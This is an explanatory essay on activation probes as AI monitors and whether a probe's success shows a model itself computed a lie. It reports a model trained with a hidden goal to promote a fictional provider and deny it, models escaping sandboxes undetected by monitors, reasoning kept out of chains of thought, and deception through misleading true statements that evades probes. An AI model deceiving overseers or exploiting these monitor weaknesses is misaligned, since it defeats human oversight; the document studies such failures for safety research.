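# Monitor capacity and attribution: when a probe reads a language model and when it does the task itself

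## Monitors that read a model's activations

An activation monitor is a program that watches a language model, called the *subject model*, by reading its *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers and AI companies use these monitors to flag lies, sabotage and requests for help with cyberattacks. The most common kind is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict from the activations some property of a text, such as whether it contains a lie. When a probe flags a lie correctly, it may have picked up an answer that the subject model had already worked out. Or the probe may have worked out the answer itself, because activations carry a great deal of information about the input text. *Attribution* is the claim that the subject model worked out the answer.

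*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, shows how the difficulty arises. The researchers gave a hidden goal to a version of Qwen3.6-27B, a language model with downloadable weights. If the system prompt (the standing instructions above a conversation) marked the user as an enterprise customer, the model answered questions about computing hardware by steering the user towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and denied doing so when asked. For users on the free tier, it behaved like the original model. When a user asked whether there was a company it was supposed to mention in infrastructure advice, the model answered no to both enterprise and free-tier users.

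The researchers scored each denial by appending the question "Did you respond truthfully?", filling in "Yes." as the model's reply, and running a probe on the resulting activations. They then subtracted the probe's score for the same transcript with "No." filled in. A higher result suggests a lie. The enterprise denial scored +7.50, and the free-tier denial scored −14.34, close to the middle of the range for honest answers.

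Hollinsworth and colleagues could check these scores because they had trained the model. Its written reasoning for the enterprise user also included the goal and the need to hide it (they removed that reasoning before running the probe). An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have only the score and the transcript, and would have to decide whether the model knew it was lying or the probe had inferred a lie from the text. The two transcripts differ slightly in the customer label ("enterprise" or "free") and the wording of the denials. It seems unlikely that the probe relied on the label, since it was trained on a general collection of lies and not on this model's denials, but one pair of scores can't rule that out.

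The denial might also not be a lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Training may have changed the belief, or it may have produced a reflex with no belief behind it. In either case there would be no lie to detect, so a low score from a lie-detection probe would be correct.

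### Layers, tokens and activations

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer has two main parts. An attention module moves information between token positions, so that the vector for one word reflects the words before it. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small neural network, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

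Both parts add their output to the existing vector and do not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describe the running total as a shared channel, the *residual stream*. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

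where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention module has made its addition. An activation, for the purposes of most probes, is the value of $h_\ell$ at one token position.

This sum begins with the vectors of the input tokens, and the model adds everything it computes to them. An activation can therefore hold both information about the text and the results of what the model has computed from it. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the Bird Labs case, the final "Yes." comes after the system prompt, the user's question and the denial, so its activation may carry information about all three. Later layers can overwrite earlier information, but addition does not remove information about the text by default.

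A monitor's *input span* is the set of layers and tokens it reads at once. A 1,000-token transcript in a model with 60 layers and vectors of 5,000 numbers produces 60,000 activations, or 300 million numbers. Hollinsworth and colleagues used only six layers, spaced evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, and only the tokens of the last user turn and the last reply.

### Training a probe and setting its threshold

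A probe learns from labeled transcripts. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 of them, half containing a lie, and adapted most from existing datasets. In one group, the assistant had given a true or false answer, and the researchers appended a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" followed by "Yes" or "No". A "Yes" after a false answer is a lie, and so is a "No" after a true one. These lies are *contextual falsehoods*, meaning that the transcript contains enough to show that the statement is false. The Bird Labs denial is an *introspective falsehood*, because its label depends on what the model believes, and the transcript doesn't reveal that.

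The researchers run the subject model over every transcript, record the chosen activations and fit a classifier to them. The simplest classifier is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight and adds the results to a constant:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

A standard function converts the score $s$ into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to reduce a penalty that grows when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong label. The subject model stays fixed. On a new transcript, the monitor takes activations from the same places, computes the score and flags the transcript if the score exceeds a chosen *threshold*.

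Two kinds of measurement describe how well a probe works. One is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose a probe gives four lies the scores 9, 7, 4 and 2, and five honest answers the scores 5, 3, 1, 0 and −2. The lie has the higher score in 17 of the 20 possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.85.

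The AUROC doesn't depend on any threshold, but a working monitor needs one. With the threshold at 3.5, the probe in the example catches three of the four lies and wrongly flags one of the five honest answers, a *false-positive rate* of 20%. Raising the threshold to 6 removes the false alarm, but the probe then catches only two of the lies. In real use the false-positive rate has to be very low because most traffic is harmless. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless requests produce 10,000 false alarms.

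A threshold can also fail while the ranking stays intact. Suppose every score in the example drops by 5 on a new kind of conversation. The AUROC is still 0.85, but the threshold of 3.5 now catches only one lie out of four. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found something similar when they tested a linear probe on models with hidden beliefs. They had set its threshold to flag 1% of the replies in a standard set of ordinary instructions and answers. On the new models, its median AUROC was 0.75, well above guessing, but its median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) was 0.52, where guessing gives 0.50.

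Cooney and colleagues also re-examined a widely used deception probe from 2025, whose developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. The released code set the threshold incorrectly. With the error corrected, they measured 73.2%. A single reported figure for a probe can therefore be misleading, regardless of whether the probe reads the model or does the task itself.

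### Why monitors read activations

The most practical reason to use a probe is cost. A company can have a second language model read every conversation, but if that model is about as capable as the first, this can double the bill. A probe adds only a little arithmetic, because the subject model already produces its activations when it answers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best performed about as well as a prompted language model at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system used the probe for most cases and sent the 8% it was least certain about to a language model. This system made fewer errors than either alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. Google has since put probes of this kind into the public versions of Gemini. They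 remain fragile in some respects. For example, probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the team changed their design.

The other reason is that the text a model writes is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Monitors commonly read an agent's actions together with its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

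The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reports some of the institute's figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten work can leave more out of its chain of thought. In the weakest of the institute's simulated sandboxes, 45% of the escape attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering a monitor that sees only actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

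OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chain of thought. It links better pretraining to stronger reasoning without written steps, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data to greater control over what the written steps contain. The paper describes measures of these two abilities as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. Activations are an obvious thing to monitor instead, because a model has to compute them whether or not it writes anything down.

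### Thermometers and craftspeople

Researchers used probes to study networks before using them as monitors. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers measuring temperature at many places at once. They made sure the probes had no influence on the network. In one network, ResNet-50, the error rate in identifying objects fell from 94% for probes near the input to 31% for probes on the last layers. They took this as a measurement of the network, whose layers gradually rearrange an image until a simple classifier can sort it.

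Alain and Bengio's probes measured how convenient a layer's information was to use, which they distinguished from how much information the layer contained. A layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer before it. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw computer code. Both contain the same information, but a person who needs to run away can use only the photograph. Convenience depends on the reader, so a probe's result depends partly on the probe.

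The same paper reports a result that casts some doubt on the comparison of probes to thermometers. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across layers that had not been trained. The random layers mixed the pixels in a way that the probes could exploit. Alain and Bengio also cautioned that a probe with too many inputs might fit even random labels, which would make its readings meaningless.

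In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun, from a language model's activations. They asked whether a probe's success shows that the activations encode grammar or only that the probe has learned the task itself. If the activations preserve the input completely, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training examples can learn any task from them. Hewitt and Liang therefore proposed thinking of probes as craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

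A lie detector can also succeed by working out for itself which statements are false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that answers questions from a stored list of replies, some of them false. Its internal state would presumably show no common pattern when it gave a false reply, so a classifier could not learn to detect false replies from that state. A capable enough detector could still identify them if it had the correct answers. A probe that did this from a real model's activations would be good at detecting false statements, but its success would not show whether the model knew they were false.

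A probe's *capacity*, in Hewitt and Liang's sense, is roughly how many different rules for turning inputs into labels it can learn. A linear probe has little capacity. The probe that scored the Bird Labs denials has much more, since it is a small transformer, the same type of network as the subject model, and combines information across tokens and layers. Extra capacity may help if the subject model has computed that it is lying but the evidence is spread over many activations in a form that a linear probe cannot use. It may also help because the probe can do more of the inference itself. Either would raise the AUROC. The difference may hardly matter for a filter that blocks requests for cyberattacks, but an auditor who wants to know whether a model is lying needs to tell the two apart. Higher capacity may therefore improve detection while weakening the case for attribution.

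## Four different claims a successful probe might support

When a probe predicts a property correctly, researchers may draw any of four conclusions about the subject model:

- Presence: the activations contain enough information to determine the property.
- Ease: a simple reader, such as a linear probe, can extract it.
- Computation: the subject model worked out the property itself. This is the claim of attribution.
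- Use: the model's later processing depends on the result, so its output would change without it.

A probe that succeeds on new examples establishes presence, and a linear probe that succeeds also establishes ease. Computation and use need further evidence.

The mere presence of information in a model's activations reveals little about the model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about a grammatical property as the original sentence does. Philosophers have long discussed this weak sense of carrying information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the examples of smoke carrying information about fire and thermometers about temperature. Smoke carries this information without working out that there is a fire.

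### An example with two facts

Suppose a subject model reads a document and writes a reply. Let $a$ be 1 if the document says X and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b$ be 1 if the reply says X and 0 if it doesn't. A monitor has to predict whether $a$ and $b$ differ, a relation called *exclusive or*, or XOR.

| Document says X ($a$) | Reply says X ($b$) | Disagreement | $a + b - 2ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
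| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 0 |

Suppose first that the activations hold only $a$ and $b$. A linear probe computes $s = w_1 a + w_2 b + k$ and reports a disagreement when $s$ is above zero. It needs $w_1 + k > 0$ and $w_2 + k > 0$ to be right about both disagreements, and these add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2k > 0$. It needs $k \le 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + k \le 0$ to be right about both agreements, and these add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2k \le 0$. No values of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $k$ satisfy both, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four cases right. It can get three by reporting a disagreement whenever $a + b$ is above 0.5, which is wrong only when both say X.

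The ranking is even worse, because every linear score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 when the four cases are equally common. A positive weight on $a$ raises one disagreement above one agreement, but it also raises the other agreement above the other disagreement.

A quadratic reader avoids this difficulty because it can multiply $a$ and $b$, and $a + b - 2ab$ is correct in all four cases. In a second subject model, the activations also hold a number $d$ that is 1 when the document and the reply disagree. A linear probe can score 100% on this model by putting all its weight on $d$. The quadratic reader scores 100% on both models, so its score can't show whether the subject model made the comparison.

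*DirectProbe* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) describes prediction as a total amount of work that the representation and the classifier share. The quadratic reader does the comparison in the first model, whereas the subject model has already done it in the second.

Checking a reply against its context is always a task of this form. In the follow-up questions of Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, let $a$ now mean that the earlier answer was true, and $b$ that the follow-up reply affirms it. The reply is a lie exactly when $a$ and $b$ disagree.

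For a linear reader of $a$ and $b$ alone, the "Yes" score minus the "No" score is always $w_2$, so the difference gives no information about the earlier answer. For the quadratic reader, the difference is $1 - 2a$, which is +1 after a false answer and −1 after a true one. The researchers' transformer probe can learn to combine facts in this way, so it could succeed whether the subject model has compared the two facts or only kept track of each. Real activations hold far more than two or three numbers, however, and a linear probe may find something in them that approximates the comparison.

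### How the claims come apart

The model that holds only $a$ and $b$ shows presence without ease. If the question is instead whether the document and the reply *both* say X, the same model shows ease without computation. The linear rule $a + b > 1.5$ is now right in all four cases, even if the subject model has never combined the two facts, because the probe combines them by addition. So a linear probe can also do part of the task itself.

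Lopsided data can also make a property look easy. If the document says X in every training transcript, a disagreement occurs exactly when $b$ is 0, so a linear probe that reads only $b$ scores 100%. The same probe would be wrong on every transcript whose document doesn't say X.

Lie detection has a version of this problem, which *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls *perfect aliasing*. Suppose researchers tell a model to be honest in half of the trials and to deceive in the other half. Let $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ be the rates at which it actually lies under each instruction. A reader that recognises only the instruction will agree with the label "the model lied" at the rate

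$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

If the model lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 95% of the time when told to deceive, its behavior matches the instruction 95% of the time. If it always complies, the match is perfect, and the probe's accuracy can't show whether the probe detects the lie or the instruction.

This may partly explain a result from Cooney and colleagues. When they prompted models to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models, but when they trained models to lie, every detector based on activations or on the model's output probabilities did much worse. A probe that relied on the instruction to lie would fail this way, but so would one that relied on a real internal sign of lying that the training had weakened.

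A model could compute $d$ even if its later layers didn't use it. The four claims aren't strictly ordered, however. A model could also compute the disagreement but store it inconsistently, such as $d$ on some topics and $1 - d$ on others. A linear probe that doesn't account for the topic would then fail, even though the model had computed the answer every time.

### Harding's account of representation

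*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property and doesn't merely correlate with it. The activations must carry information about the property (*information*), the system must use this information to perform its task (*use*), and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to represent the property incorrectly (*misrepresentation*). Harding treats these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete definition.

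A researcher tests the information criterion by training a probe and checking whether it predicts the property on new examples. To test the use criterion, the researcher removes some of the activation's information about the property, leaves its information about other properties unchanged, and checks whether the model's output gets worse.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher moves the activation towards the correct value and checks whether the output improves. In Harding's hypothetical example, a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation to mark "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

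Information in this sense matches the presence claim, and Harding's use criterion matches the use claim above. Harding has no separate criterion for computation, which comes in through the question of how the model's later layers interpret an activation. Nobody can observe this directly, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers. A change counts as reducing the information only if it does so for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in.

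The XOR example shows why this choice matters. If a researcher removes $d$ from the second model but leaves $a$ and $b$ intact, a linear probe can no longer detect every disagreement, but a quadratic reader still can. If the later layers can multiply, as those of a large model probably can, then removing $d$ has not removed the information. Harding regards the choice of plausible stand-ins as an open problem, and accepts that when two properties can't be separated, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

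For deception, the property is that the reply contradicts what the model believes. A probe can test for information about this property. The model would be using that information if, for instance, it drew on the fact that it had lied to keep its later answers consistent with the lie. It would be misrepresenting the property if it registered a lie where there was none, perhaps because it had lost track of what it said.

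Some philosophers would drop the last criterion, the possibility of error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that it needn't be part of a test for representation, because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. But errors are useful evidence about attribution. If a model misreads a document, a probe that reads out the model's conclusion should make the same mistake. If the probe is correct instead, it must be getting its answer some other way.

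### What it takes to read a belief

A lie detector of this kind depends on the model having beliefs that a probe can find. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) accept that language models may well have beliefs, since tracking what is true could help a model predict text, but they have doubts about the probes.

To train a probe for truth, researchers need statements they can label with confidence. Among such statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify online. A probe that had learned one of these properties instead would do just as well on the test. Some researchers avoid labels by training a probe to be coherent, so that the probabilities it gives to a statement and to its negation add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this doesn't single out truth either. The probability that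 a statement is both true and commonly believed, and the probability that it isn't both, also add up to 1.

Their experiments suggest that the worry matters in practice. Following an earlier study by Azaria and Mitchell, they trained probes on LLaMA 30b, a language model from 2023. The probes classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly, although their training data came from other subjects. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. When the training data also included 550 labeled negations on another subject and the plain version of every test sentence, accuracy on the negated versions rose only to between 53% and 60%.

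This is the XOR problem again. A negated sentence is true when the plain statement is false, so its truth depends on combining the plain statement with the word "not". The original training data contained almost no negations. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored nearer 20%, so these probes had probably learned something less clear-cut.

Even a probe that generalised perfectly might not be reading a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of his uncle, who is always wrong. The nephew's forecasts are accurate and rest entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them or act on them when he buys shares. In Harding's terms, the forecasts satisfy information but not use. A linear probe could extract them easily, because it can reverse a prediction by changing the sign of a weight. A probe may likewise turn a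 model's states into correct answers that the model doesn't itself hold.

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for belief-like representations in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). Such a representation should be accurate on matters where the model ought to be right, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model when it generates text. All four are matters of degree. They consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant here, because anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly.

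They illustrate use with a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers push its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and it then recommends the newspaper, this is some evidence that it was relying on the representation. Most cases would be harder to interpret, because what a model does with a belief depends on its aims. For example, true beliefs can help a model inform people if it is honest or mislead them if it is deceptive.

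Reading a belief is still different from reading a lie. Let $a$ now mean that the model believes X, and $b$ that its reply says X. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a test of this kind from multiple-choice questions. They kept only questions that the model answered the same way ten times out of ten in a neutral setting, then used a hint to push it towards a different answer. They also removed replies that mentioned the answer key, so that the transcript wouldn't reveal the lie.

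Unless the probe can answer the questions itself, it must get the belief from the subject model. It could still compare that belief with the reply on its own. Its success would then show that the model had a belief, but not whether the model had represented the contradiction between that belief and its reply.

Deception also doesn't always involve a falsehood. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false. In such cases the model's reply matches its belief, so a probe that looks for a mismatch between the two can't detect the deception, however well it reads the model.

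### Properties the model ignores or computes only when asked

According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, the easiest situation for a deception detector would be a model with an internal feature that always activates when the model deceives. This feature might help cause the deception, or it might be a by-product. A by-product would be like $d$ in a model whose later layers ignore it. In that case, the model has computed that its reply contradicts the document, so attribution is correct. But the feature fails Harding's use criterion, and the case for calling it a belief is much weaker under Herrmann and Levinstein's standards.

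A monitor could still rely on a side product, since it needs only a dependable sign of deception. But further training could remove this feature, because the model's performance doesn't depend on it. Suppressing the feature also wouldn't stop the model from deceiving.

A model can also compute a property only because someone has asked about it. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest putting "I want you to think hard about the following sentence" before a statement, in the hope of making its truth easier for a probe to find. If this works, the probe may be reading a judgment that the model would not otherwise have made.

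Hollinsworth and colleagues add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" before running their probe, and this could have the same effect. A model might write a false denial without comparing it with anything until it processes the question. A high score might therefore mean that the model can identify its denial as false when asked, not that it represented the denial as false while writing it.

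A claim about computation therefore needs to specify where in the transcript the computation took place. A follow-up question cannot change the activations at the denial, because information never passes back to earlier tokens. To find out whether the model represented the denial as a lie while writing it, an auditor would have to probe those earlier activations.

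## Why a powerful enough reader succeeds on almost any representation

Even if the auditor probes the tokens of the denial itself, a powerful probe might still work out the answer from whatever those activations preserve of the text. In its general form this worry rests on three premises, where a *reader* is any program that predicts a label from activations:

1. A model's activations preserve nearly all of its input.
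2. The label is a function of the input, so the same input always has the same label.
3. A reader with enough capacity and enough labeled examples can learn that function from the activations.

If all three are true, such a reader will succeed on the subject model and on any other network that preserves its input, even an untrained one. Its success therefore can't show what the subject model has computed.

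In symbols, let $x$ be the input, $E(x)$ the activations and $y = g(x)$ the label. If no two inputs produce the same activations, then $E$ has an inverse, and the reader

$$r(h) = g(E^{-1}(h))$$

is right about every input. It recovers the text and then does the task. The formula makes no demands on $E$ except that it has an inverse.

In the extreme case, the probe is a full language model that reads the subject model's first layer, where the activations encode little more than the tokens. Researchers could train a small adapter to convert these activations into a form the probe can process, and the probe would in effect be reading the transcript. If it detected a lie, almost all of the computation needed to detect it would have taken place in the probe rather than in the subject model.

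Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that some image-captioning systems already work like this. Their developers freeze a network that processes images and train a language model to write captions from its output. If we treat the language model as a probe, it has clearly learned to write captions itself, because nobody trained the image network to produce text. But the image network may have recognised a dog in the picture, so different networks can do different parts of a task.

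### The data processing inequality

Information theory has a standard way to state the first premise. The *entropy* $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about a label $Y$, measured in bits. A label that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit. The *mutual information* between the label and some activations $Z$ is the amount by which knowing $Z$ reduces this uncertainty:

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

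The *data processing inequality* says that processing a signal cannot add information about where it came from. A model computes each layer from the one before, so if $X$ is the input and $Z_\ell$ is the full set of activations at layer $\ell$, then

$$I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;Z_1) \ge I(Y;Z_2) \ge \dots \ge I(Y;Z_L)$$

This applies to all the tokens of a layer together, but a single token's activation can gain information from one layer to the next, because attention brings it in from earlier tokens. If every layer preserves the input completely, all these quantities are equal.

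Mutual information therefore does not capture the difference that matters for attribution. In the XOR example, with the four cases equally common, each subject model's activations contain exactly 1 bit about the disagreement, even though only the second model made the comparison and stored the result.

Real probes can seem to violate the inequality. In *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) used probes on the activations of a 24-layer speech model to identify which of 76 words a short recording contained. A linear probe extracted the most information from the middle layers, which made it look as if the earlier layers contained less. A small neural network extracted more, and retraining all the layers above the probed one extracted the most. Choi and colleagues count those retrained layers as part of the probe. On this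 view, the earlier layers already contained the information, but in a form the linear probe couldn't use.

### Should researchers always use the strongest probe?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue that if the purpose of probing is to measure mutual information, researchers should always choose the probe that performs best, however complex it is.

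Their reasoning starts from the penalty that a probe pays during training. A probe $q$ gives a probability to each possible label, and its average penalty, the *cross-entropy*, is

$$H_q(Y \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) + D$$

where $D$ measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the correct ones. $D$ is never negative, so $H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid Z)$ is never more than the true mutual information. Every probe underestimates it, and the best probe comes closest. Pimentel and colleagues therefore reject Hewitt and Liang's question of whether a representation encodes grammar or the probe has merely learned the task. In terms of information, they see no difference between the two.

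The same reasoning undermines probing as a way to study models. A perfect probe would measure how much information a sentence carries about its grammar, which is a fact about the language. It would give the same result for any network that preserved the sentence.

Pimentel and colleagues also tested multilingual BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector reflecting the sentence around it. They compared it with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks as probes and kept the one that did best on validation data. The table shows their results for predicting parts of speech, such as noun or verb, in five of the eleven languages. The last column gives BERT's advantage as a share of the original uncertainty.

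| Language | Uncertainty at the start (bits) | Left after reading BERT | Left after reading fastText | BERT's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 8.8% |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 4.4% |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.5% |
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −2.0% |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −4.2% |

BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. On a second task, predicting the grammatical relation between two words, it did better in all eleven, but by 12% at most. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the word itself contains most of what a reader needs to identify its part of speech, so labeling parts of speech is not a very informative test of a model. They urged researchers to study how easily a reader can extract information, but did not propose a way to measure this.

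The negative figures are impossible in theory. BERT's vector for a word identifies the word, and the word determines its fastText vector, so BERT's vector must contain at least as much information as fastText's. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative figures to limited training data. Even deep probes, selected from 50 attempts, fell short of the perfect reader that the limiting argument assumes.

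In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction by rearranging the same equation:

$$H_q(Y \mid Z) = H(Y) - I(Y;Z) + D$$

A probe's penalty can be lower because the representation contains more information or because the probe has learned the task better. Separating these two terms does not show whether the model or the probe did the task. In the XOR example, $I(Y;Z) = 1$ for both models and a quadratic probe can bring $D$ to zero on both, although only one of the models made the comparison.

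The equation is more useful for comparing layers with a fixed kind of probe. If every layer preserves the input, $I(Y;Z)$ is the same for all of them, so any difference in the penalty comes from $D$. $D$ then measures how hard each layer makes the task for that probe, which is the idea behind later measures of *usable information*.

### Four sources of capacity

A reader's capacity can come from the type of formula it uses, the activations it takes as input, the labeled examples used to train it, and the information it already contained before training.

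Researchers call the set of formulas available to a probe its *function class*. For an activation $h$ of $d$ numbers, the linear probe computes $s = w \cdot h + b$. A two-layer network computes

$$s = v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + c) + b$$

Each of the $m$ rows of the matrix $W$ produces a linear score, ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, and $v$ combines the results. The width of the network is $m$. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses a probe of this kind with width 64.

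A quadratic probe adds a weight for the product of every pair of numbers in the activation:

$$s = h^\top A h + w \cdot h + b$$

*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) extends this formula to products of three or more numbers. Its safety classifier can stop after the linear part or add the more complex terms.

The matrix $A$ is very large, but a *low-rank* version replaces it with a sum of $R$ squared linear scores:

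$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{R} \lambda_i (u_i \cdot h)^2 + w \cdot h + b$$

With $d = 5{,}000$, these probes have the following numbers of adjustable parameters:

| Probe | Formula for the count | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $d + 1$ | 5,001 |
| Low-rank quadratic, $R = 10$ | $(R+1)(d+1)$ | 55,011 |
| Two-layer network, $m = 256$ | $m(d+2) + 1$ | 1,280,513 |
| Full quadratic, symmetric $A$ | $d(d+1)/2 + d + 1$ | 12,507,501 |

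The quadratic term alone accounts for about 12.5 million of the last figure.

Parameter counts are a poor guide to which tasks a probe can do. The rule that solves XOR, $a + b - 2ab$, equals $(a-b)^2$ when $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1, so a low-rank probe needs only one squared score to compute it. A linear probe can't compute it from $a$ and $b$ alone, even with 300 million weights, enough to read every activation from a 1,000-token transcript.

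The second source is the input span. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that each activation depends only on the text up to its token. A monitor that reads only the document's tokens can therefore find $a$ but has no access to $b$ in a later reply, however powerful its formula is. A monitor that also reads the reply's tokens has access to both.

More labeled data can increase what a probe detects even if its formula stays the same. *Before the Choice* (2026) reports a sensitivity check on a probe that reads activations of 5,376 numbers. The score rose from 0.394 to 0.621 to 0.752 as the number of training problems rose from about 218 to 421 to 852. The first score was low more because the probe had too few examples than because the activations lacked the information.

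The last source is knowledge from pretraining. A probe that starts from random weights has to learn from its labels what a contradiction is, while a language model can already recognize one and has learned many facts about the world, so it may need few labeled examples or none. Counting trained parameters is especially misleading here because the adapter in the first-layer example might be no larger than a linear probe, but the reader as a whole would have the abilities of a language model.

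### How many labels a linear probe can memorise

Whether a linear probe is too simple to learn a task by itself, as researchers often assume, depends on how many examples it trains on. With $d + 1$ or fewer, it can almost always fit any labels, even random ones.

A linear probe labels every example correctly if it satisfies one equation per example, $w \cdot h_i + b = y_i$, where $h_i$ is the example's representation and its label $y_i$ is 1 or −1. These equations have $d + 1$ unknowns, the $d$ weights and the constant. If there are at most $d + 1$ examples and they are in *general position*, which means that no three points lie on a line, no four lie on a plane, and so on, the equations have a solution whatever the labels are. With $d = 5{,}000$, a linear probe can therefore fit random labels on 5,001 such examples perfectly.

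Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the full count. A linear rule with a constant term can produce

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

of the $2^N$ possible labelings of $N$ points in general position. For four points in a plane this is $2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14$ of the 16. When the points are the four combinations of $a$ and $b$, the two missing labelings are XOR and its opposite.

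By this formula, a linear probe can fit every labeling of up to $N = d + 1$ points and exactly half the labelings of $N = 2(d+1)$ points, which is 10,002 points for $d = 5{,}000$. Cover therefore describes the capacity of a linear rule as two random patterns per weight. The same count applies to a quadratic probe if each product is treated as an extra number in the activation, so a full quadratic probe could fit any labels on about 12.5 million suitably placed examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues had 163,016 training transcripts. With that many examples, a linear probe on one activation of this size could fit almost none of the possible labelings, while a full quadratic probe could fit all of them if the examples were suitably placed.

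The change from fitting to failing is abrupt in high dimensions. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) derives where it occurs for normally distributed data. With random labels split evenly between two classes, it occurs at two examples per dimension, as Cover found. If 90% of the labels are the same, it occurs at about four per dimension, or nearly 20,000 examples for $d = 5{,}000$. This matters for monitoring because the behavior of interest is usually rare. Labels that depend on the data are even easier to separate.

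### Success on new cases

A probe that has memorised 5,000 coin flips scores 100% on its training set and about 50% on new flips. Researchers therefore test probes on examples left out of training.

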